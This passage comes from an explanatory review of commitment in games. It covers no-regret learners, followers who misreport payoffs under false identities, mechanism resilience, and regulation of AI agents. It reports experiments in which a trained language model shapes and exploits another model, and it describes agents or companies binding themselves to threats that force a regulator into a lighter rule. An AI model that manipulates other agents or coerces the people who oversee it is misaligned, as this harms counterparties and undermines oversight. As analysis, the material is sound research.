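The learner is at least safe from threats. Regret is calculated with the leader's moves held fixed, so a no-regret learner ignores how its choice today might affect the leader's move tomorrow. In the first section, the leader earned 3.99 by threatening to punish Left. Against a no-regret learner, such a threat can't get the leader past Deng and colleagues' limits, which hold even for leaders who react to the learner's past moves. Ignoring future reactions also prevents cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma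 against tit for tat, a no-regret learner comes to defect almost always, because defecting gives a higher payoff in every round.

The cap can take a long time to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader has a Stackelberg value of 0 but can earn *r*/ε a round if the learner's average swap regret is *r*. Here ε is the small payoff that the learner gives up by playing the leader's preferred action. With ε = 0.01 and an average swap regret of 0.005, the leader can earn 0.5 a round.

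Hartline notes that low swap regret in its ordinary form is not enough in games with private information, such as auctions with private values, or in games with several moves in sequence. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) reports that learners cannot efficiently minimise the fullest version of swap regret in these games, but can minimise a weaker version, profile swap regret, which researchers developed in work on resisting manipulation.

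A group of learners may be exploitable even if each one has no swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the owner of an online marketplace, who may gain by changing strategy over time. The sellers could act as a single learner if they shared secret random numbers, but competitors may not trust one another, and regulators tightly restrict what competitors share.

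Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness, as long as every seller uses its prescribed algorithm. In each round, the algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among the sellers, which can take extremely long in large games. They show that no fast alternative exists unless Nash equilibria can be computed fast. Leading several learners can also be harder than leading one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a leader facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value.

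### Choosing an algorithm is also a commitment

An agent that visibly runs a particular learning algorithm has committed to a rule for responding to the other player. The other player can choose the best sequence of moves against that rule, so the learner is in a sense the leader. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) study which algorithms are sensible commitments for a learner that doesn't know its opponent's payoffs.

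One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every opponent, and clearly better against some. In certain games, Exponential Weights and a wider family of standard methods are Pareto-dominated, so there is little reason to commit to them there. No algorithm Pareto-dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm. An opponent can reach the same long-run outcomes against any no-swap-regret algorithm, so a developer can choose between them on grounds such as speed.

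No-swap-regret algorithms are not the best choice against every opponent. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract problems in which both sides gain if the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate. A learner with some idea of its opponent's payoffs can often do better with an algorithm designed for the opponents it expects. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to compute the best no-regret algorithm efficiently when the learner knows how likely each type of opponent is. The algorithm in effect offers each type a pattern of play, and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from it.

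This fallback resembles the punishment in a program equilibrium, except that the learner can carry it out without reading anyone's code. As with any commitment, the opponent must still be able to check which algorithm it faces.

### What the leader needs to know

A leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may not even get its Stackelberg value. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, there is a no-regret learner that keeps the leader well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. Such a learner can hide its preferences with moves that add only a little regret.

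The leader can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates its strategy. Suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better against the leader's last mixture. The leader can search for the mixture at which the learner changes direction. It tries a mixture in the middle of the range, watches which way the learner moves, rules out half of the range, and repeats the test on the other half. If each player can see the other's exact probabilities, seven tests locate this mixture to within one percentage point. If they see only individual moves, each test takes many rounds.

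The leader needs this precision because, as the third section mentioned, the best mixed commitment is usually fragile. *Pure or Unstable* proves that in almost every finite two-player game, the best commitment is either a single action with one clear best response, or a mixture that relies on the follower to break a tie in the leader's favour. If the follower strictly preferred its response, the leader could gain by shifting its mixture slightly towards an action with a higher payoff. The best mixture therefore leaves the follower indifferent between responses, so a learner can choose one that hurts the leader without adding any regret.

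The loss is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −*W* and *W*, and *W* is large, the probability that its best commitment is a mixture that risks a loss of less than Δ is at most roughly proportional to Δ/*W*. Moving to a safer mixture nearby helps only if the leader knows roughly where the tipping point is.

### Followers who pretend

A follower can exploit a leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs. In the U and D game, suppose the column player convinces the leader that it will always prefer Left, whatever the leader does. The leader's best commitment is then U, which gives the leader 2 and the column player 1. If the column player had been honest, it would have received about 0.5 and the leader almost 3.5. Once the leader has committed to U, the column player can keep up the pretence without losing any payoff, because Left is its best response to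 U.

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) builds on a general result that a follower can, by misreporting its payoffs, bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value. This value is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the U and D game, the maximin value is 2, the same as the leader's Nash equilibrium payoff, so a lie can remove the whole advantage of committing first.

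Chen and colleagues show that a follower can find the most profitable lie about its own payoffs without knowing the leader's payoffs. The follower approaches the leader under many false identities, reports different payoffs each time, and observes the leader's commitment. The number of attempts grows only moderately with the size of the game. Because the follower then behaves exactly as the lie implies, the deception is almost impossible to detect. Computing the leader's best countermeasure is NP-hard in general.

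Online platforms seem especially vulnerable because they set terms for each customer, and customers can easily open another account. The attack requires the leader to treat every report as coming from a new and honest follower. A platform that limits accounts or does not tailor its terms would reveal much less, but would also lose some of the benefit of committing to different strategies against different followers.

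### Do language models learn like this?

Language models are not reliable no-regret learners. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that models could keep their average regret falling in many simple repeated decisions and games, but not in all. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) cites more recent evidence that models without special training still struggle with simple such tasks.

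Language-model agents also do not always give the best response to what they have seen. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a model repeatedly played against an opponent that defected at random at a fixed rate. The model usually began by defecting to raise its score, but tended to switch to cooperation if the opponent cooperated, even though its moves could not influence the opponent. If the opponent defected early on, the model was slow to cooperate. A leader might therefore gain by cooperating first and defecting later, but the experiment included no opponent that changed its behaviour.

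In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested exploitation more directly by training two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, to play each other. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so its training rewarded it for how its play affected the learner's updates. The shaper also saw a running count of earlier outcomes. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

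| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, the shaper got roughly what a leader would get by committing to drive straight. In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, it got far more than its Stackelberg values of 1 and 0, respectively. A no-regret learner could not lose that much in a long game, because it would defect in the prisoner's dilemma and could secure an average of about 0 in matching pennies. The results therefore show how vulnerable a learner can be without a no-regret guarantee.

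In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper followed a path similar to the two-phase plan above. It first cooperated less, then held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the same effect.

The payoffs come from games played after training had stopped, so the learner could no longer adapt. They show that the shaper had taught it a bad strategy, but not how long it would have kept that strategy if it had gone on learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used only one small model, which chose between two moves and couldn't discuss them. Larger models might be harder to exploit, or better at exploiting others.

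Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners mostly hunted hares, whereas the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag with it in every run.

Many deployed models do not update their weights after each interaction, so an opponent can't train them in this way unless their developers later use the conversations as training data. The models can still adapt within a conversation, and an opponent can search for messages that they respond to badly. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) therefore models the follower as a probability distribution over replies to a message. The leader can then choose the wording as well as the commitment, because two messages that describe the same commitment may get different responses.

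Negotiation experiments show how much followers differ. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money. The rate was 0.6% for middle-tier models and 0.0% for the strongest. The theory of commitment assumes that a follower never accepts less than it can secure for itself, so a leader might extract more from a weak model than the theory predicts. The strongest models no longer seem to have this weakness, and a simple program that checks the profit would protect the others.

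A stronger model did not always get a better deal. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to models from other companies. How the two sides divided the gains depended most on the patience set in their prompts, meaning how heavily each agent discounted later agreements, and both agents knew these settings. An owner in a hurry can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. If the other side can verify the instructions, this is a form of commitment through delegation. Liang and Xu find that a well-chosen setting can noticeably raise the owner's profit, though the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

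A developer who wants an agent to resist exploitation could use a separate no-swap-regret algorithm to choose, for example, among a few price levels, while the language model handles the conversation. This would work only if the developer can list the actions and measure their payoffs. Even then, the model could give away information or agree to something outside the list. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* instead proposes training models to minimise swap regret directly, but studies this only in a very small network.

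## How might a mechanism be designed to resist commitments?

A developer can make one agent harder to exploit, but a mechanism designer has to protect every participant, and nobody yet knows a general way to do this. Landis and Schwartzbach leave techniques for designing resilient mechanisms to future work. Their 2025 paper, *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, added that they do not fully understand what makes some contracts resilient. They fear the problem is "unfixable", because the attacks are too powerful to avoid systematically. Some designs resist particular attacks, though this usually involves a tradeoff.

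### Removing the threat or the gain

An attacker needs both a workable threat and something to gain, as the escrow contracts showed. Landis and Schwartzbach mention a trivial case in which nobody has anything to gain, because all the players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it in equilibrium. If the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, commitments only add moves by players who all want the same thing.

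Hidden moves complicate this. In the stag hunt from the previous section, both hunters prefer the stag, but if they choose at the same time, both catching hares is also an equilibrium. A hunter who commits to the stag removes that equilibrium, so the game isn't resilient under the strict definition, even though the commitment helps both hunters. In any case, people rarely need a mechanism when they all want the same thing.

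A game is also safe if no player's payoff depends on what the others do. Suppose a seller charges a fixed price of 5 and has enough items for everyone. Buyers who value an item at 6, 8 and 10 each buy one and gain 1, 3 and 5. One buyer's commitment can't affect another's gain, so the others have no reason to respond to it.

A fixed price can resist commitments even when there are only two items, if the seller chooses among the three buyers by lottery. Any buyer who asks for an item has at least a two-thirds chance of getting one, whatever the others do. With only two items, nobody can get a better chance unless somebody else accepts a worse one. The seller earns 10, compared with 12 in the auction, and the buyer who values the item most may not get one. The lottery also works only if buyers cannot enter more than once under different names. Buyer 3 could still pay buyer 1 about 1 to stay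 away, but this would leave both better off and cost the seller nothing.

If Ethereum used a lottery to choose among transactions that all pay the base fee, users would no longer compete through tips when demand jumps, but those with urgent transactions could no longer pay to go first.

A seller who prefers an auction can set a reserve price and refuse to sell for less. In the auction with values of 6, 8 and 10, a reserve price affects the bidders just as the base fee did in the fourth section, so bidder 2 refuses the lottery if the reserve is above 4. Even if an attack succeeds, the seller collects the reserve price for each of the two items. But the seller has to know roughly what the items are worth, because a reserve above 8 would leave one of them unsold.

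Designers can also weaken threats by giving players a good alternative, as the wholesaler's offer did for the supplier in the third section, though somebody has to pay for the alternative.

### Lotteries can help either side

In the auction attack, the random tie-break is the other bidders' reward for complying. Removing it would not protect the seller if the leader can also make payments. For example, the lottery offer failed when the values were 2, 8 and 10. With those values, bidder 3 can promise to bid two cents if bidder 2 also commits to two cents and bidder 1 commits to one cent, and can pay bidder 1 ten cents for agreeing. Bidder 1 would otherwise get nothing, and bidder 2 gets 7.98 instead of about 6, so both accept. This version works however far apart the values are.

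Chance protects the seller in the fixed-price sale because buyers get a place in the lottery without having to obey anyone. It protects the escrow contract because the arbiter sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who demands a false dispute might lose money.

### Restricting, hiding and shuffling commitments

A designer who controls the commitment device could limit what players can commit to. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies a leader that can only commit to a range of actions, which it picks publicly from a fixed list. Both players then choose their actions at the same time, and the leader must stay within its range.

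In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 4 minus their total output. Producing *q* units costs a firm 3*q* − 0.4*q*². The table compares three levels of commitment.

| What the leader can commit to | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3.09 |
| "Below 1.5" or "at least 1.5" | 1.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 2.50 |
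| Any exact output | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 3.00 |

With only two ranges to choose from, the leader commits to producing at least 1.5, which is more than it would like. It loses most of the gain from committing, and customers pay the lowest of the three prices. But the restriction doesn't protect the follower, which still leaves the market.

Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the list divides the leader's options into unbroken ranges, the leader earns at least its lowest equilibrium payoff in the game without commitment and at most its Stackelberg payoff. Other restrictions can leave the leader worse off than it would be without commitment. For example, a leader that must choose between "more than 1/8 and up to 1/3" and "anything else" can earn only 0.08 in equilibrium. The same results apply when a mediator sees the leader's exact action but tells the follower only which group it belongs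 to.

Another restriction lets commitments depend on the other players' actions but not on their contracts. This makes the options much simpler. In a game with two players and two actions each, a player has only four possible reaction functions. But Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that reaction functions can still support every outcome in equilibrium, including very bad ones, if there are at least four players, or three players with at least three actions each.

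Hiding commitments would stop threats, but it would also stop useful promises. The programs in the sixth section, for example, stopped cooperating when they knew too little about each other. Players who want a threat to be known may also get around the secrecy, as the seller in Goharshady's escrow attack did with a second deposit.

A designer could instead randomise the order in which commitments take effect. In the original shop game, a fair draw would give the shop 4 and the supplier 3 on average, compared with 3 and 4 without commitments, so the shop would still gain. In the fence game, Ida's threat works in only one of the six orders, with Ida first, Jon second and Kay third. A random order would remove the reason to pay for speed, but only if players couldn't improve their odds by submitting many copies of a commitment.

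### Building conditional commitments into the rules

A designer can let everyone make commitments through the mechanism instead of trying to prevent them. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) does this for public goods, which benefit everybody, including people who do not pay for them.

Suppose three players each receive the total of all contributions, minus half the square of their own contribution. Each player does best to contribute 1, whatever the others do, so each ends up with 2.5. If each contributed 3, they would get 4.5 each.

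In Heitzig's mechanism, all players submit rules at the same time. A player's rule sets the most it will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions, and this maximum may not fall when the others contribute more. The mechanism carries out the largest contributions that satisfy all the rules. If three players each submit "I will contribute 3 if both of the others contribute at least 3, and otherwise 1", everyone contributes 3. A player who changes its rule can only increase its own contribution or make the others fall back to 1, so nobody gains by changing.

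The mechanism also has many worse equilibria, because any outcome that gives everyone at least 2.5 can be an equilibrium. In one of them, player 1 contributes 1 and gets 6.5, while players 2 and 3 contribute 3 each and get 2.5. If players 2 and 3 both contributed 2 instead, they would get 3 each. Heitzig proves that the outcomes that survive all such joint changes are exactly the core, meaning the outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by acting alone. Everyone contributing 3 is in the core. Some public-goods problems have an empty core, so in those problems no outcome survives every joint change.

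Simultaneous submission is essential. If player 1 can bind itself first, it can announce, "I will contribute 3 if both of you contribute at least 3.9, and otherwise 1." The others can get at most 3 each if they refuse, but they get about 3.2 each if they comply, in which case player 1 gets 6.3. Everyone still does better than without any commitments, but player 1 takes most of the gain.

Heitzig also simulates three countries that cut emissions and revise their rules over 30 years. In nearly all of the 100 simulations, they end up at or near the core. But the plan with the highest total welfare is outside the core, because the country with the cheapest cuts would make most of the cuts and benefit least. Heitzig writes that an ordinary equilibrium could still support this plan, but by the paper's formula that country's welfare would fall from 5.5 to 0, so it would refuse unless the other countries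 paid it to take part.

The same mechanism can harm people outside it. Heitzig shows that three competing firms can treat cuts in their output as a public good among themselves. In the example, the firms would raise the price from 1.75 to 2.50, the monopoly price.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest running a similar scheme through a smart contract. The contract collects the players' reaction functions and deposits, finds investments consistent with all of them, and pays out the money. For public goods, they favour the rule "match the average investment of the others, rounded down". Suppose two of three players use this rule and the third never invests. If the first two each started by investing 10, their investments would fall to 5, then 2, 1 and 0, so the third player gains nothing by free-riding. The rule is also safe, as defined in the third section.

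### Commitments that leave nobody worse off

A designer might accept only commitments that produce safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a game is played that are guaranteed to leave no player worse off than under default play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice.

By default, each country claims the disputed part of the seaway by announcement or with its navy. If both send their navies, they fight a damaging war. The countries could instead agree to each write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, reveal their choices at the same time, and then act on them according to a rule fixed in advance. Each cell below gives the default payoffs, followed by the average payoffs under the agreement.

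| | Announce | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce** | 2, 2 → 3.2, 3.2 | 0, 5 → 2, 5 |
| **Navy** | 5, 0 → 5, 2 | −10, −10 → −4, −4 |

The agreement can produce these payoffs because controlling the whole seaway is worth much more than controlling part of it. If one country writes "navy" and the other writes "announce", a lottery gives the first country the whole seaway two times in three and the second country the whole seaway otherwise. Winning is worth 8 and losing costs 1, so they average 5 and 2. If both write "navy", a coin toss decides between the war and joint control of the disputed part, for an average of −4. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this case, but their own formula gives −4.)

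Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries face the same strategic problem as before. If they therefore write down what they would otherwise have done, neither can end up worse off, and they don't need to predict which outcome they would have reached. This matters because each country may expect to get 5 by default. No outcome gives both countries 5, so both might reject an ordinary compromise.

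The agreement reduces the damage from commitments but does not remove the first mover's advantage. A country that has already committed to "navy" still gets 5, although the other now gets 2 instead of 0. The guarantee covers only the players, so two countries could use such an agreement at a third country's expense.

Earlier proposals for safe Pareto improvements often needed players to show how their representatives make decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use only promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, so courts or reputation could enforce them. They find that a computer can quickly determine whether an agreement like the one about the seaway exists, if it may use lotteries. If players can only promise not to take certain actions, the same question is NP-complete. If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit jointly,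 a safe improvement exists whenever some possible default outcome leaves room to make everyone better off. (This is after removing actions that are always worse than some alternative.)

### When promises of payment backfire

The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that promises of money can make a game worse, even though such promises seem safer than threats because they offer other players something extra. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken.

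| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The players' total payoff is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. Suppose the row player promises to pay the column player 20 if this happens. That outcome would then give the row player −19, so it would rather crash than swerve. The column player therefore has to swerve, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1 without ever paying the 20. The players' total payoff falls to 2.

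Geffner and colleagues propose letting players promise payments only in small steps. In each round, every player can add promises up to a fixed limit. The promises then become public, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. In the Chicken example, the row player has to promise more than 11 before it prefers crashing to swerving. That would take 12 rounds with a limit of 1 per round, and the column player can refuse to continue after the first.

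The protocol can still support useful payments. Suppose two players each get 0 from their usual equilibrium, while another outcome would give player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a payoff of −3. Player 1 promises player 2 an additional 1 in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs from that outcome to 4 and 3. If player 1 stops early, both return to the usual equilibrium and get 0.

Geffner and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the protocol can support any division of the largest possible total payoff that gives every player more than the original equilibrium does. The original equilibrium must survive one round of promises, because the players need it as a punishment. The number of rounds grows as the limit per round shrinks. The protocol can't prevent a player from promising the 20 through a separate contract, so a designer would have to control every way of making binding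 promises.

### Outsiders who offer contracts

People outside the game can also use promises of payment. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two players choose at the same time.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is always better for the row player, so the two players normally choose Bottom and Right and get 10 each. Now suppose an outsider makes a binding commitment to pay the row player 2 whenever it plays Top, unless the row player pays the outsider 3. If the row player refuses, the promised money makes Top its better action. The column player then switches to Left, and the row player gets 6, including the 2 from the outsider. Paying the outsider 3 would leave the row player with 7, so it pays.

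The row player can defeat this with a contract of its own. It declines the offer and promises the column player 2 for playing Right. They then play Top and Right, the row player gets 9, and the outsider loses 2. A second outsider could also threaten to make such a promise unless the first pays it 2. The first would do better to pay and keep the remaining 1.

Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players that use a common no-regret learning method. The row player learned to decline the original offer and play Top, so the outsider lost money and the row player got 6 instead of the 7 it could have had by accepting. As the previous section explained, threats work badly on such learners.

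A proof of resilience covers only the players and payoffs in the original game, so it doesn't protect against outsiders who change those payoffs. The fixed-price sale with ample supply is an exception, because an offer of extra money can hurt a player only by changing what someone else does, and no buyer in that sale is affected by anyone else's choice.

### Can players trust the designer?

So far, we have assumed that the mechanism's operator follows the rules. In the fixed-price sale with two items, buyer 3 has a two-thirds chance of gaining 5, or about 3.3 on average. If the operator secretly rigged the lottery so that buyer 3 was certain to win, the two could share the extra gain of about 1.7.

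Chung and Shi showed in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) that blockchain fee mechanisms cannot fully avoid this kind of problem. When block space is limited, a mechanism can make truthful bidding best for every user and also rule out profitable deals between the block producer and a single user only if it accepts no transactions and pays the producer nothing. This holds even for mechanisms that randomise.

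*What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* (2022) uses a standard of collusion-proofness that is narrower than Stackelberg resilience. It requires that honest play give the producer and up to a certain number of users their highest joint payoff, even after they see everyone else's bids. Landis and Schwartzbach object that this standard covers only a limited class of contracts. It does not cover users who organise against the producer, as in the auction attack, or threats that force somebody else to comply.

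Chung and Shi's theorem therefore doesn't show that a resilient fee mechanism is impossible. The fixed-price lottery resists commitments by users if the producer runs it honestly, although it fails Chung and Shi's test.

The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way no individual bidder would notice. A sealed second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer can add a fake bid, as described in the second section. A first-price auction is credible, because the winner pays its own bid, but it gives bidders a reason to bid less than their true value. Credibility doesn't imply resilience either, because bidders can carry out the auction attack in both formats.

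Designers usually make a mechanism trustworthy by publishing it, but this can reveal their costs or other secrets. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells how the poet Goethe tried to sell a manuscript with a secret reserve price. He gave the price to his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher, and the publisher offered exactly that amount.

Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with cryptography. The designer first sends a message that commits to a mechanism without revealing it, and proves that the mechanism has certain properties, for instance that honest bidding is best. The players then submit their bids, and the designer announces the result and proves that it follows from the committed mechanism. The players learn only the proven properties, the result and whatever they can infer from these and the bids. The guarantee depends on standard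 assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve in practice.

A secret reserve price could also hinder the auction attack, because the leader would not know the lowest bid the seller would accept. If the reserve is 5 and everyone bids a few cents, nobody gets an item. The designer could in principle prove that a hidden mechanism is resilient, but would first have to find the proof. Players should not assume that a hidden mechanism has any property the designer hasn't proved.

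### Checking a small mechanism

For a mechanism with two players who see every earlier move, a designer can check for attacks as follows:

1. List everyone who can affect the result. If the operator or an arbiter can act strategically, they count as players too, and this simple test no longer applies.
2. Draw the game tree with every move the rules allow, including ones that seem pointless, such as sending garbage or letting a deadline pass.
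3. Estimate both players' payoffs at every end point and find the equilibrium by backward induction.
4. Choose one player as the attacker and calculate the other's security level, the most it can guarantee itself.
5. Look for an end point that gives the attacker more than the equilibrium does and gives the other player at least its security level. If there is one, the attacker can bring it about by committing first.
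6. Swap the players and repeat, then vary any payoffs that are uncertain.

If a player gets the same payoff at several end points, ties can matter, and the full algorithm from the third section is safer.

Suppose a seller's agent writes a good or a poor report for a price of 10. A good report costs 6 to write and is worth 15 to the buyer, while a poor one costs 2 and is worth 8. The buyer's agent pays the price and a deposit of 3 into a contract, reads the report, and then accepts or cancels. If it cancels, it gets the price back, and the seller either returns the deposit or contests the cancellation. Contesting destroys the deposit and costs the seller 1.

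| Report | Buyer | Seller's response | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Accepts | | 5 | 4 |
| Good | Cancels | Returns deposit | 0 | −6 |
| Good | Cancels | Contests | −3 | −7 |
| Poor | Accepts | | −2 | 8 |
| Poor | Cancels | Returns deposit | 0 | −2 |
| Poor | Cancels | Contests | −3 | −3 |

Without commitments, the seller never contests, because contesting only costs it money. The buyer would therefore cancel after a poor report, so the seller writes a good one and the payoffs are (5, 4).

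The check reveals an attack by the seller. If the seller tries only to hurt the buyer, it writes a poor report and contests any cancellation, so the buyer's security level is −2. Accepting a poor report also gives the buyer −2, and it gives the seller 8. The seller can therefore wait until the buyer has paid, commit to this strategy, and earn 8. The buyer has no attack of its own, because it already gets its highest possible payoff without one.

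The designer can fix this by reducing the deposit to less than 2, the buyer's loss from accepting a poor report. With a deposit of 1, the buyer would rather cancel than accept a poor report, so its security level rises to −1 and the attack fails. The contract is then fully resilient, although a smaller deposit does less to discourage the buyer from cancelling without good reason.

A computer can run this check on any two-player tree it can store, if players see every earlier move. But even a modest auction can produce a tree that is far too large: ten bidders with 100 possible bids each produce 10²⁰ possible combinations of bids. Hidden moves and a third player also make the test NP-hard, as the third section showed. Designers of larger mechanisms have to use the mechanism's structure to prove it safe, or search for particular kinds of attack. A search can show that a mechanism is unsafe,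 but finding nothing doesn't rule out other kinds of attack.

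## What follows for rules meant to govern AI agents?

A regulator, platform or auditor usually assumes that it leads by fixing a rule, and that agents then do the best they can under it. If the agents or their owners can bind themselves before the rule is final, whoever sets the rule may be the follower.

### When the governed side goes first

A regulator chooses between a strict and a light testing rule for AI trading agents. The company that runs the agents then stays in the market or leaves.

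| Rule | Company | Regulator's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Stays | 4 | 1 |
| Strict | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Light | Stays | 2 | 3 |
| Light | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

The company prefers to stay under either rule, so the regulator picks the strict one, which gives the regulator 4 and the company 1. If the company first signs a contract to shut down its agents permanently under the strict rule, the regulator would get 0 from the strict rule and 2 from the light one. It therefore picks the light rule, and the company gets 3 without having to leave.

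The regulator could avoid this by making the strict rule irrevocable before the company signs. But public bodies often publish drafts and consult before they decide, which gives companies time to commit, and legislatures can usually repeal their own laws. Having an alternative supplier may be a better defence. If a competitor filled the gap when the company left, so that the regulator got 3, the regulator would choose the strict rule despite the threat. The threat works best for a company, or a group of companies, that the regulator can't easily replace.

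### The Grim Forker

Hajjar (2024), in *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, works through a case like this on a cryptocurrency exchange. Liquidity providers deposit the tokens that traders buy and sell, and share the trading fee. The exchange's governing body, usually the holders of a special token, can take part of that fee as a protocol fee. (Uniswap had not yet turned on its protocol fee when Hajjar wrote.) The exchange's code is public, so anyone can launch a copy, or fork, that charges no protocol fee.

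Traders prefer the larger exchange, so providers don't simply move to the copy. Hajjar assumes that a fifth of traders use only the larger exchange, to avoid paying two transaction costs, and that the rest split their trades in proportion to each exchange's reserves. If neither exchange charges a protocol fee and the larger one holds 60% of the reserves, it gets 68% of the trade. Providers then earn more there, so they move in until its share of the reserves is also 68%. Its share of the trade rises to 74% in the next round, and eventually to 100%.

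A protocol fee weakens this pull. Let *f* be the trading fee, *φ* the protocol fee and *σ* the share of traders who use only the larger exchange. Once a copy has some trade, the larger exchange wins the whole market if *φ* is at most *σf*. Between *σf* and 2*σf* it settles at a share of *σf*/*φ*, and above 2*σf* it loses the whole market. With a trading fee of 0.3% and *σ* at 20%, these limits are 0.06% and 0.12%. But a copy with no traders earns its providers nothing, so no provider wants to move there first. Without a coordinated move, the governing body could take almost the whole trading fee.

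(Hajjar concludes that a typical protocol fee of 0.06% is safely below the first limit. This rests on a slip: the paper defines the trading fee as 1 − *γ* but then sets *γ* itself to 0.003. With consistent numbers, the typical fee is exactly at the limit, so the larger exchange's monopoly is less secure than Hajjar suggests.)

The Grim Forker is a smart contract that coordinates the move. Providers deposit their tokens through it, and it places them on the original exchange, where they earn the usual fees. In every block, the contract checks whether the protocol fee is above a set threshold and whether the contract holds more than half of the exchange's reserves. If both are true, it launches a fee-free copy of the exchange, moves its reserves there and locks them in for a set period. Before the move, providers can withdraw at any time.

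Suppose the contract holds 60% of the reserves and its threshold is 0.03%. If the governing body raises its fee to 0.1%, the copy becomes the larger exchange. The original keeps 32% of the trade in the first block, 19% in the second and 11% in the third, and its share keeps falling towards zero. By Hajjar's equations, the most the governing body could collect after the increase is about what it would collect in two and a half blocks at the threshold fee. It therefore does better to keep the fee at 0.03%, unless it hardly cares about the future.

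This conclusion assumes that the providers own no governance tokens, that the contract costs almost nothing to use, and that the governing body acts as a single patient player. It also assumes that providers can move all their reserves in every block, which makes the punishment much faster than it would be in practice. Hajjar believes that the game is not Stackelberg resilient but leaves the full proof to later work, along with the question of whether any protocol fee mechanism is resilient.

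In the equations, providers who switch together take most of the trade with them and no longer pay a protocol fee, so they would do better to leave at once than to accept a fee of 0.03%. Hajjar avoids this result by assuming that a fork has other drawbacks, such as the loss of a known brand. The contract is therefore partly a threat and partly a way for providers to make a switch that none of them would make alone.

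The coordination part carries over most easily to AI agents. Agents that sell goods or computing work through a platform could join a similar contract, and they could find and read it faster than people. The contract would need a platform that depends on its members, a rule that the contract can observe, and an alternative that members could move to. The model does not require AI, however.

The threat is weaker against a public regulator. A state can enforce its laws against companies that switch platforms, and a joint boycott may break competition law. A regulator also doesn't depend on fees, and if it would rather have no market than an unsafe one, companies can't sway it by threatening to leave. The threat is stronger where companies can move to another country and still serve the same customers.

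### How often to audit

Even an overseer who moves first still has to choose a good rule. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an auditor who publicly fixes the probability of checking each kind of claim. The auditor could be a benefits agency that checks what applicants say they own.

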